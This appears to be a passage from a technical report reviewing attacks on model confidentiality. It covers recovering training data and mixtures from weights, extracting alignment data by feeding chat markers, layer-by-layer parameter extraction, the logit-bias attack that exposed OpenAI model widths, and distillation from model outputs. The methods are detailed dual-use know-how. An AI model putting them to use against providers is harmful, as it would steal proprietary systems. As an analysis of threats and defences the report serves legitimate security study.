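The method assumes that the attacker knows the optimiser, but a wrong guess makes little difference. Morris and colleagues tested three optimisers for the original model and the same three for the copy, in all nine combinations. Perplexity with SELECT stayed between 1.97 and 2.73, while random text never got below 3.39. The choice of pool matters far more. Accuracy on DBPedia was 11% with film reviews as the pool and 59% with Wikipedia, so an attacker needs a fair idea of what kind of data to look for. The experiments were also small, with texts of at most 64 tokens and a single round of fine-tuning, whereas commercial models go through several rounds with different aims.

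### WARP: estimating the mixture

A thief might settle for knowing the proportions of a dataset, such as how much of it was code. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates these from the same weight difference. It creates 15 artificial checkpoints between the base and fine-tuned models, and at each one calculates how strongly sample texts from every category would push the model towards its final weights. Texts from categories that made up more of the training data should push harder on average. A formula or a small neural network then converts the averages into percentages. The network is more accurate, but to train it the attacker has to fine-tune dozens of extra models on known mixtures.

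The tests used BERT and the smallest GPT-2, with 40 mixtures for each of four datasets. The error is the average gap between the true and estimated shares. With an error of 0.05, a true mixture of 40, 30, 20 and 10% might be estimated as 45, 25, 25 and 5%.

| Method | Error on BERT | Error on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Counting sample texts that look like training examples | 0.063 | 0.141 |
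| WARP with a formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

WARP is quite accurate on BERT. On GPT-2, which is closer in design to current language models, its error is only about a third lower than that of guessing equal shares. By these figures, it beats counting individual texts by 27% on BERT and 26% on GPT-2, although the paper's text gives 35% and 30%. Oddly, the artificial checkpoints worked better than real ones saved during training. Huang, Goyal and colleagues think this is because the artificial ones follow a straight line, without the noise of real training.

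WARP requires more access and knowledge than SELECT. The attacker must have the base model, know the list of categories, and be able to draw labelled samples from the same source as the training data. The categories in these tests were the labels in a classification task, such as one to five stars for a review, not data sources like books or code. The paper leaves open whether the method would work on large models trained in several stages.

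### Recovering a base model that was never released

A developer can make both methods harder by releasing only the fine-tuned model. This protection fails if there are several LoRA versions, because Spectral DeTuning can then recover the base. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, explain how it works. Each fine-tuned matrix is

Wᵢ = W + Mᵢ

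where W is the hidden base matrix and Mᵢ is version i's correction, a combination of only a few simple patterns. The algorithm starts by guessing that W is the average of all the fine-tuned matrices. It subtracts this guess from each version, keeps only the few strongest patterns in what is left, and treats those as the correction. Removing the corrections and averaging again gives a better guess at W, and the algorithm repeats these steps until the guess stops changing. The core of it takes eight lines of Python, needs no training data and never runs the model.

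Five fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, downloaded from a public marketplace, were enough to recover its base weights almost exactly. Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, took 12 versions after ordinary fine-tuning and eight after a further round of training on human preferences. In the second case, the typical squared error per weight was about 10⁻²², compared with 10⁻¹¹ for a plain average of the versions. The recovery took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

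Horwitz and colleagues could check their answers because the bases in these tests were already public. They knew of no developer that had released several LoRA versions of a large model while hiding the base, so their work was mostly a warning to future developers. The method also doesn't cover full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change freely and the corrections have no simple structure to exploit.

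When only one fine-tuned version is available, people can still imitate the base model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 without its base model. Within two weeks, Jack Morris, the lead author of the SELECT paper, had published a version that behaved like a base model, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*. It continues text freely and doesn't write out its reasoning first. But subtracting its weights from OpenAI's would not give the true effect of fine-tuning, because OpenAI didn't start from those weights.

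### Getting a model to repeat its training examples

Running a model is sometimes easier than analysing its weights. The fine-tuning data for chat models has special markers around each message, and these markers usually don't appear in earlier training. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls its raw input and can give it the opening marker of a user's message with nothing after it. The model then generates a plausible user message, often followed by an answer. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these texts are close copies of fine-tuning examples.

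Barbero and colleagues needed models with published training data to check whether the models' output copied it. They generated a million texts with OLMo 2, a fully open model from Ai2, and compared each with the 939,000 examples in the model's first fine-tuning dataset. Comparing letter by letter found almost no matches. One text reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed the incorrect options in a multiple-choice list, so its letter-by-letter similarity was only 0.70. A comparison by meaning scored the same pair at 0.99. The researchers estimate that letter-by-letter matching misses at least nine tenths of the copying.

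They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples. On seven of eight benchmarks, the resulting model beat one trained on the original data or scored within 5 percentage points of it. On school mathematics problems it scored 78.5%, compared with 73.8% for the other model. It did much worse at following precise instructions, scoring 50.3% compared with 66.2%, probably because few of the extracted examples contained such instructions.

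These scores don't show how much of the benefit came from recovering the original data. The extracted examples include answers written by the model, so training on them is also a form of distillation. Gemini 2.5, a much stronger model, also filtered and processed them. For a model with unpublished data, a thief could extract examples the same way but couldn't tell which were real training data. Barbero and colleagues, for instance, extracted convincing fine-tuning questions from Qwen2.5 but had nothing to check them against. The method also doesn't work directly through an API, because the provider adds the markers.

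Comparing the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models can also reveal what fine-tuning taught. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes running both models on the same texts and ranking tokens by how much fine-tuning raised their logits. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a method that exaggerates the difference between the models at every step of generation, so that the new material dominates the output. The method recovered specific made-up facts from models fine-tuned on a narrow subject. It also found a fictional character that nobody had meant to include, which was in the training data because the AI model that wrote the data had kept inventing the same person. Both methods suit narrow fine-tuning, and a broad dataset with hundreds of thousands of varied examples would be much harder to summarise this way.

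### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read the weights of small networks directly. As Ahmed (2026) summarises in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, the model named the game one network had learned to play and the language a tiny transformer had trained on. It could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic.

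Ahmed tested a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude received the weights as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the network. It was good at local arithmetic and worked out that one network had stopped after about three training steps. These networks store a running average of how much their internal signals vary. With standard settings, the average starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so a value near 0.9³ = 0.729 suggests three steps. This is a case of reading the training procedure from a file, but it worked only because training had barely begun. After 50 steps, less than 1% of the starting value would be left, and most language models don't store such averages.

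Claude was much less reliable about the data. It mistook Japanese characters for handwritten digits, and networks trained on photos of fast food for classifiers of CIFAR-10, a famous set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.6% accuracy for an animal classifier, and labelled the output for trees "frog". When Ahmed rearranged the outputs of a real CIFAR-10 network, Claude grouped them correctly but labelled them in the usual order, and got every pair wrong. A correct guess about a famous dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the weights. Most of these tests were run only once, and following 125,000 numbers without a calculator may be too hard for any reader.

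Results are much better when the model has tools. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, let GPT-6 Astra write and run programs, but not train anything. It passed 83% of 1,461 tests on small networks, including all 448 whose answers can be determined from the weights alone. Some of the tests concern training history, such as working out which groups of labels someone merged when fine-tuning a photo classifier. Nearly all the failures, 241 out of 243, involved networks trained on data rather than built by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra did far better than its predecessor on a set of the hardest tasks. But the networks tested are far smaller than a language model with billions of weights.

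### Pretraining data and reinforcement learning

None of these studies recovers a large model's pretraining data from its weights. SELECT and WARP both need the starting weights, which for a base model are random numbers that the developer rarely publishes. SELECT also relies on early gradients pointing roughly towards the final weights, which is reasonable for a short round of fine-tuning but much less so for pretraining on trillions of tokens.

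The nearest result uses the tokenizer, which comes with every open-weight model. Developers build most tokenizers by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair in a body of text. The order of the merges therefore ranks pairs by frequency, and *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses that ranking to estimate how much of each kind of text was in the mixture. Suppose that "th" occurs 10 times per page of English and twice per page of code, "in" occurs 8 times per page of English and once per page of code, and a semicolon followed by a new line occurs 6 times per page of code and never in English. If "th" was merged first, it was more common than the semicolon pair, so at least 29% of the text was English. If the semicolon pair was merged next, ahead of "in", at most 38% was English. Thousands of merges narrow the range much more,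 and in tests with known mixtures the estimates were very accurate.

The method estimated that the text used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer was 39% non-English, and that the text used for GPT-3.5's and Claude's was about 60% code. The models themselves may have been trained on a different mix. Meta, for example, copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes another approach that estimates a model's mixture from the text it generates. Both approaches recover only proportions, not the documents or the rules for filtering them, and filtering was a large part of the recipe for SmolLM2.

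Outsiders have recovered some of the questions used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to answer questions and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Barbero and colleagues generated 100,000 texts from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained this way on mathematics, and found questions copied word for word from its training set. They hadn't expected this, because reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to reproduce the questions, yet it had made some of them about a million times more likely. In a second experiment, they trained their own model on 57,000 mathematics questions and extracted a set of the same size from it, again using Gemini 2.5 to remove bad examples. A fresh copy of the base model trained on the extracted set did about as well as the first model on four mathematics benchmarks.

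Both training runs used the same method, so the experiment recovered questions and answers but not how to train on them. A thief would still have to find out how the developer scored the model's attempts, how many attempts the model made at each question, and which settings kept training stable. SELECT can't easily recover these details, because in reinforcement learning the same answer can move the weights in opposite directions depending on its score. To calculate the change, an attacker would need the scoring rule, which is part of what they are trying to find. DeepSeek-R1 would be an obvious test, since its weights and those of its base model are public and outsiders have long speculated about its training data. Morris and colleagues mention it as a motivation for their work but did not try SELECT on it.

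## Calculating hidden weights from a model's answers

Most of the methods above need the weight file, but customers of a model such as Claude or GPT get only its answers. They can train a second model to imitate those answers or, more ambitiously, treat the answers as equations and try to solve for the weights, which is called parameter recovery. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) explains that two models can make matching predictions without having the same weights, so a good imitation is not evidence that anyone has recovered them.

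### A classifier with three unknowns

In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues attacked simple models that companies offered through APIs (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, *Navigating the Deep*, 2025). The APIs returned precise confidence scores with each answer, and for the simplest models these scores are enough to calculate every weight.

Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance p that an applicant will repay a loan from two numbers, income x₁ and debt x₂:

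p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)))

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b are secret. Rearranging the formula gives an ordinary linear equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

An outsider can now choose inputs that isolate one unknown at a time:

| Income | Debt | Model's answer | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 | b = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ = 2 |
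| 0 | 1 | 0.0180 | −4 | w₂ = −3 |

The outsider needs one query for each unknown, which means three queries here and 785 for a classifier of this type that reads the 784 pixels of a small image. If the bank rounded its answers to whole percentages, the outsider would still get close, with weights of 1.99 and −2.90. If the bank returned only "approve" or "refuse", the three answers would be refuse, approve and refuse, and the outsider would need many more queries to find where the decision changes.

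### Finding the points where neurons switch on

Weights are harder to calculate in networks with hidden layers because the output isn't a single linear formula. In many of them, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and replaces the result with zero if it is negative, a rule called ReLU. The network's output is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, and its slope changes abruptly when one does. The inputs where a neuron switches are called its critical points.

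A small network in *Navigating the Deep* shows how much a critical point gives away. It has two inputs, x and y, and one of its neurons computes 0.5x + 2y − 5. An outsider who doesn't know this can hold y at 2 and measure the output around two values of x:

- At x = 1 the output is 9, and at x = 1.01 it is 9.02, so the slope is 2.
- At x = 3 the output is 12.5, and at x = 3.01 it is 12.515, so the slope is 1.5.

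Some neuron must have switched in between. The two straight lines meet at x = 2, so the critical point is (2, 2). The measured slope in the y direction is 2 before this point and 0 after it. Crossing the point changes the slope by 0.5 in x and by 2 in y, so the neuron weights y four times as heavily as x. Its total is zero at (2, 2), so it must compute some multiple of x + 4y − 10. The true formula is half of this expression.

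The outsider can't tell which multiple it is. A change in the next layer can compensate for its size, but the sign matters because x + 4y − 10 and −x − 4y + 10 switch on in opposite halves of the plane. Once the outsider knows a layer completely, they can calculate its output and attack the next layer the same way.

Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov introduced this layer-by-layer attack in 2020. They treated it as a codebreaking problem because many ciphers also alternate linear and non-linear steps. According to *Navigating the Deep*, they recovered a handwritten-digit classifier with 100,000 weights using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computing. But they found the signs by trying combinations, whose number doubles with every neuron. A layer of 16 neurons has 65,536 combinations, and a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

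In 2024, Isaac Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to get the signs of the weights in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a power of the network's size instead of doubling with each neuron. They tested it on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights. They started from the correct absolute values and recovered only the signs, although the result is sometimes described as recovering the whole network. Later researchers found that the 2020 method for the absolute values fails beyond the third layer.

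Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues were the first to recover deep networks from start to finish. The largest network they recovered had eight hidden layers of eight neurons each and about 25,000 weights, nearly all in the first layer. Recovering it took more than 900 million queries and about 19.5 hours on a desktop processor. They recovered 99.9% of the weights that affect the output, but the missing 0.1% affected the output for about a quarter of inputs, mostly because of a single weight. On the remaining inputs, the copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's. With 16 neurons per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer.

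### Labels, unknown designs and rounding

These attacks need the network's complete numerical output, but researchers have extended them to networks that return only a label, such as "cat". An attacker can still find inputs where the label is about to change. These inputs form a boundary that is flat except where it bends because a neuron switches on or off. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) uses these bends to find the neurons. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the slowest step by several orders of magnitude. However, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that some neurons almost never switch, so the number of queries can grow much faster than the original analysis suggested.

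Keeping the architecture secret does little to protect small networks. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with image classifiers in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the picture. The weights the attack recovers for such a neuron are zero outside its patch, so the pattern of zeros reveals the size and spacing of the patches. They recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, whether it returned full scores or only labels.

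Rounding is a more serious obstacle. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically assume 64-bit arithmetic, whereas many practical models use 16 bits. In the example above, a 16-bit number near 9 can change only in increments of about 0.008, so the two measured slopes would come out as 2.34 and 1.56, and their difference as 0.78 instead of 0.5. Larger steps would help here, but in a big network another neuron would probably switch within the larger step.

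All of a network's outputs bend at the same critical point, so *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) combines them to reduce the error. The improvement was clearest with 32-bit numbers.

Language models add further difficulties. Their inputs are tokens, so nobody can raise an input by 0.01 and measure the slope. The models also contain attention, most use smoother activation functions than ReLU, and they are thousands of times larger than any network recovered this way.

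### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, avoided most of these difficulties by starting from the other end. The last layer of a language model multiplies a hidden vector h, the list of numbers that comes out of the earlier layers, by a matrix W to get the logits z:

z = W h

W has one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per number in h. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the model's width, which is the length of h, so only a few thousand of the tens of thousands of logits are independent.

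Suppose a model has four tokens and a width of 2, and its matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might produce:

| Hidden vector (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 10) |

The third set of logits is twice the first minus the second. Every later set will also be a combination of the first two, so an outsider who sees only the right-hand column can conclude that the model's width is 2.

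With a real model, rounding errors mean that no answer is an exact combination of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the independent directions in a set of answers and gives each a singular value, which measures how much the answers vary along it. The singular values drop sharply after the last real direction. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 complete sets of logits were enough to show the drop. The method found the width to within 1 for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model barely uses the other 11 directions.

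The same calculation recovers the last layer, but only in the form

W̃ = W G

where G is an unknown square matrix. In the four-token example, halving the first column of W and doubling the first number in every hidden vector would leave all the logits unchanged, so no number of answers could distinguish the two versions. For a model with a width of 4,096, G contains about 16.8 million unknown numbers. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, which in theory narrows G down to a rotation and roughly halves the number of unknowns. Carlini and colleagues prove that logits alone can't settle the rest.

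### Getting logits from an API

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. But OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to stop a model from using certain words. An attacker could combine these features to recover every logit.

Suppose that adding a bias of 20 to a rare token raises its log-probability to −0.1, while the token that was originally most likely now has −2.4. The rare token is 2.3 ahead with the bias, so it is 17.7 behind without it. Each query can compare four tokens with the originally most likely one, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, because it requires logits for slightly more tokens than the width instead of the whole vocabulary.

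With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the last layer and compared it with the real one. After correcting for G, the typical error per weight was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights. They didn't extract the last layers of the other three models, to keep those weights secure. OpenAI asked them not to publish the width of the GPT-3.5 models, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

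Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness and did publish an estimate, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They concluded that the width was probably 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty measurements can only raise the figure. The guess is plausible, but it depends on about 500 of their measurements being faulty.

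They inferred from the width that the model used about 7 billion weights for each token, like most known models with a width of 4,096. They added that its total number of weights could be much higher if it has expert layers.

### How providers changed their APIs

Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI, Google and other providers about the attack before publishing it. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, among other changes, stopping customers from using a bias and seeing log-probabilities in the same query.

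That makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. A customer who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model chooses that one instead, and the bias at which this happens gives the gap between the two logits. Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 queries per logit this way, compared with 0.25 when they could also see log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the extra queries as protection, but pointed out that fewer are needed once someone has mapped the space the answers lie in, because a few thousand logits then determine all the others. That person could also publish the map for everyone to use.

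Removing the bias feature would have stopped every attack known at the time, but customers use it for legitimate purposes. Adding noise to the logits protects the last layer better than it protects the width. Khilar (2026) tested this on a toy model with a width of 64 in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*. Even when the noise was about as large as the logits, the width was still readable, while the error in the recovered layer had grown in proportion to the noise. A provider can also disguise the width, as Carlini and colleagues did by adding small random signals to GPT-2 Small that made it look 1,024 wide.

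### How much of the model this is

For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, the last layer has

32,000 × 4,096 = 131,072,000 weights

These are the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, so the attack would recover about 2% of its 7 billion weights. The share shrinks as models grow, to 0.4% for LLaMA 65B, because the last layer grows with the width while the rest of the model grows faster. Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, uses its token table as its last layer, so the attack would recover more than 60% of its weights, apart from the unknown G. Those weights still couldn't produce a sentence without the remaining 18 layers, which turn a text into a hidden vector.

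A competitor gains little from the last layer. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of recovering it, and Finlayson and colleagues doubt that knowing the width would help anyone build a better model. The width gives a rough idea of a model's size, which developers often keep secret. The logits can also show which of two common methods a model uses to rescale its hidden vector, because one method removes a direction from the logits.

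### Attempts to go deeper

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer. Khilar argues that part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because many different layers produce identical answers. In one toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a hidden matrix could change without affecting any output. This rules out recovering the exact weights, but a thief wouldn't need the ones that never affect the output for a working copy.

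Several papers from 2025 and 2026 go deeper, but under much easier conditions than a real API offers. According to *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025), Allen Liu and Ankur Moitra showed that any language model with a simple mathematical structure known as low rank can be stolen in a theoretical setting. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover attention weights in a simplified setting, and describes this work as having no immediate implications. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends it to several attention heads and to a one-layer transformer.

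The largest recovery so far appears to be in Zheng, Chen and Dong's *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (3 December 2026). A transformer block is one complete layer, with attention followed by a feed-forward network. The two parts are hard to separate because an outsider sees only their combined output.

Zheng and colleagues first use specially designed inputs to measure the total effect of all the attention heads, then recover the feed-forward network, then separate the heads, and finally adjust all the weights together to fit the model's answers. Their largest block has 1,049,088 weights and took fewer than half a million queries to recover. With 64-bit arithmetic, the copy's output matched the original's almost perfectly, and with the two 16-bit formats it was off by at most 0.1% and 0.8%. Working at 16-bit precision is a real advance on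 the earlier attacks, which depended on high precision.

The block is still less than a third the size of one of SmolLM2-135M's 30 layers. It is also synthetic rather than taken from a trained language model, and the attacker knows its architecture. Most importantly, the attacker can feed the block any list of numbers and see the full list it outputs. A language model's customers can submit only tokens, each of which the model converts to one fixed list of numbers, and the output they receive has passed through dozens of layers.

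Recovering the last layer would provide part of the missing access, because an outsider could then calculate the final hidden vector up to the unknown G. Nothing comparable exists for the input side. Zheng and colleagues also describe a November 2026 method by Lin and colleagues that recovers several layers at once. Lin and colleagues tested it on small synthetic models with 128-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than the arithmetic in any commercial model.

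Nobody has published a way to recover a second layer of a commercial language model, but research on transformers has moved from single attention heads to a complete block within a year. Zheng and colleagues disclose that AI contributed substantially to their paper, and more capable AI could speed up such research.

### How much text exact recovery would take

Even a perfect method would need enough answers to determine the weights. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each and that they are incompressible, meaning that no shorter description of them exists. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token of text can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits:

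10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ / 16.6 ≈ 10¹² tokens

An outsider who sees only text would therefore need about a trillion tokens, half as many as SmolLM2-135M was trained on. Collecting them within a year would mean receiving about 32,000 tokens per second. At, say, $10 per million tokens, they would cost $10 million, which a large company or government could afford. The volume would probably attract attention before the cost became a problem.

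The true number could be much higher. A token carries 16.6 bits only if all 100,000 tokens are equally likely, and in ordinary text a few candidates usually have most of the probability. If the model were choosing between four equally likely tokens, each would carry 2 bits, and the total would rise to 8 trillion tokens. Some of those bits would also come from the random choice between tokens and contain no information about the weights.

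Other assumptions make the estimate too high. Weights are partly compressible. Many models still work well when their weights are rounded to 4 bits, which alone would cut the requirement to a quarter. The estimate also assumes that the thief wants the same weights, but a model that behaves similarly may be good enough.

It also covers only text, and logits carry far more information. For a model with a width of 10,000, each complete set of logits would contain up to 10,000 independent numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 160,000 bits, so 100 million sets could in principle be enough.

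These figures are lower bounds on the data needed, and they don't provide a method for calculating the weights from it. Even if a trillion tokens of text are enough to determine a model's weights, calculating them could take too long to be practical. How likely someone is to find a practical method is a matter of judgement, and the experts RAND consulted differed widely on how plausible such an attack is.

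## Training a copy on a model's answers

Someone can copy a model's behavior without calculating its weights by sending it many questions, saving the answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation. The original model is the teacher and the new one is the student. Unlike a copy made by parameter recovery, the student has its own weights from the start, so it can only be judged by how it performs. It can also have a different architecture and be a small fraction of the teacher's size.

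Developers also distil their own models, for example to compress a large model into a small one or merge several specialised models, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). They can see everything the teacher model calculates, whereas an outsider usually sees only its text output.

### What the student learns from each token

At every step, the student gives each token i in its vocabulary a probability qᵢ. If only the teacher's text is available, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) for one token is

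L = −ln q(y)

where y is the token the teacher wrote. With the teacher's own probabilities pᵢ, the student can learn from the whole vocabulary at once:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) includes both formulas. Its version of the second has an extra setting that can flatten the probabilities, but the paper leaves it neutral because that gave the best student models.

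Suppose the next word should be the capital of Australia. The teacher gives Canberra 70%, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the text-only loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Training on that word will raise the student's probability for Canberra and lower the other two, but the text doesn't show that the teacher gave Sydney twice the probability of Melbourne. The loss computed with the teacher's full probabilities is 0.89. Its lowest possible value is 0.80, which the student reaches only by matching all three of the teacher's probabilities.

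The copy can learn the same thing from text alone, but more slowly. If the teacher answers this question many times and picks its words in proportion to their probabilities, it will write "Sydney" a fifth of the time, and the average text-only loss will also be 0.89. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it. One advantage of using text is that the two models don't need to share a vocabulary.

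For larger students, the full probabilities may add very little. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured how much students of different sizes gained from matching a teacher's probabilities. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a student with 0.6 billion weights gained 4.3 percentage points and one with 1.7 billion gained 2.6. A student with 4 billion gained nothing, although it solved only 48% of the problems and had room to improve. One with 8 billion lost a point.

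### Why reasoning traces teach more than final answers

A reasoning trace is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. For example, if a question asks how many pens a shop has left after starting with 3 boxes of 12 and selling 7, the final answer, 29, gives the student a single number to imitate, and many wrong methods could produce it. A trace that works out 3 × 12 = 36 and then 36 − 7 = 29 gives the student two simple operations that it can reuse on other problems. A student trained on answers alone also learns to answer immediately, so it has to do all the arithmetic in one pass through its layers.

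*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares students trained on full traces with students trained on final answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 74.9% with traces and 6.1% with answers alone. On MATH, which has harder problems, it scored 44.2% and 10.4%. But traces barely helped Llama-3.2-1B on MATH, where it scored 8.2% with them and 6.5% without. A student apparently has to be able to follow a trace's reasoning before it can learn from it.

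Many commercial providers now hide the full trace and show only a summary. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained students on summaries from leading commercial models and found that this still noticeably improved the students' abilities. They warn providers not to assume that summarising alone removes the risk.

Nathan Lambert is more sceptical, writing in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that data without the real traces would be very hard to train on. The two views are compatible, because a student model can learn something from summaries but far less than it would from the full traces.

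### Early copies of BERT and ChatGPT

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model that Google had released publicly, for four tasks. They then tried to copy the fine-tuned models with access only to those models' answers. Each copy also started from the public BERT.

The easiest task was deciding whether a film review was positive. The thief sent 67,349 sentences from Wikipedia, rather than film reviews, at an estimated cost of $62. The resulting copy had 91.4% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the original. Even random strings of words produced a copy with 90.1% accuracy. Giving the thief only the chosen label instead of the probabilities lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

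Harder tasks needed more money and gave worse copies. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, a copy trained on about $388 of queries reached 77.8% accuracy, compared with 85.8% for the original. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, a copy trained on $5 of queries scored 66.8%, only 4.7 points more than always giving the more common answer. Using fifty times as many queries, for $516, raised the score to 72.7%, compared with 76.1% for the original.

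The copies were accurate, but they reproduced the original's answers less faithfully. When the task was to find the answer to a question in a passage, a copy's agreement with the original, measured by word overlap, was 86.6% on real questions but only 59.2% on garbled questions like those it had trained on. Krishna and colleagues also trained five models on the original data, changing only the random seed, and these agreed with each other just 53% on the garbled questions, so the 59.2% doesn't show that copying failed. Models seem to answer nonsense more or less arbitrarily, and a thief would have no reason to copy those answers.

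BERT was a favourable case for copying, because the copy and the original started from the same base model and each copy had to do only one task. Neither condition held for ChatGPT. In 2023 several groups fine-tuned open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim by training models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

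Benchmarks gave very different results. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model scored 20 before the training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on more conversations didn't help. The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time and the copy 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. Gudibande and colleagues give an example in which the copy's explanation of a machine learning method has the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT's but is completely wrong. Raters who don't know the subject can easily miss such errors.

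In a more successful experiment from the same paper, the researchers replaced the general conversations with about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions. After training on these, the same LLaMA model scored 27, which closed most of the gap on this narrow test. They concluded that imitation works for a chosen task, but that anyone who wants general ability should get a better base model.

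### What changed with reasoning models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which writes long reasoning traces, and six smaller models distilled from it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and did not use reinforcement learning on these models. The distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, compared with 79.8% for R1.

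DeepSeek also tried to reach the same level without a teacher, by training the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0%, far below the distilled model, and took much more computing to train.

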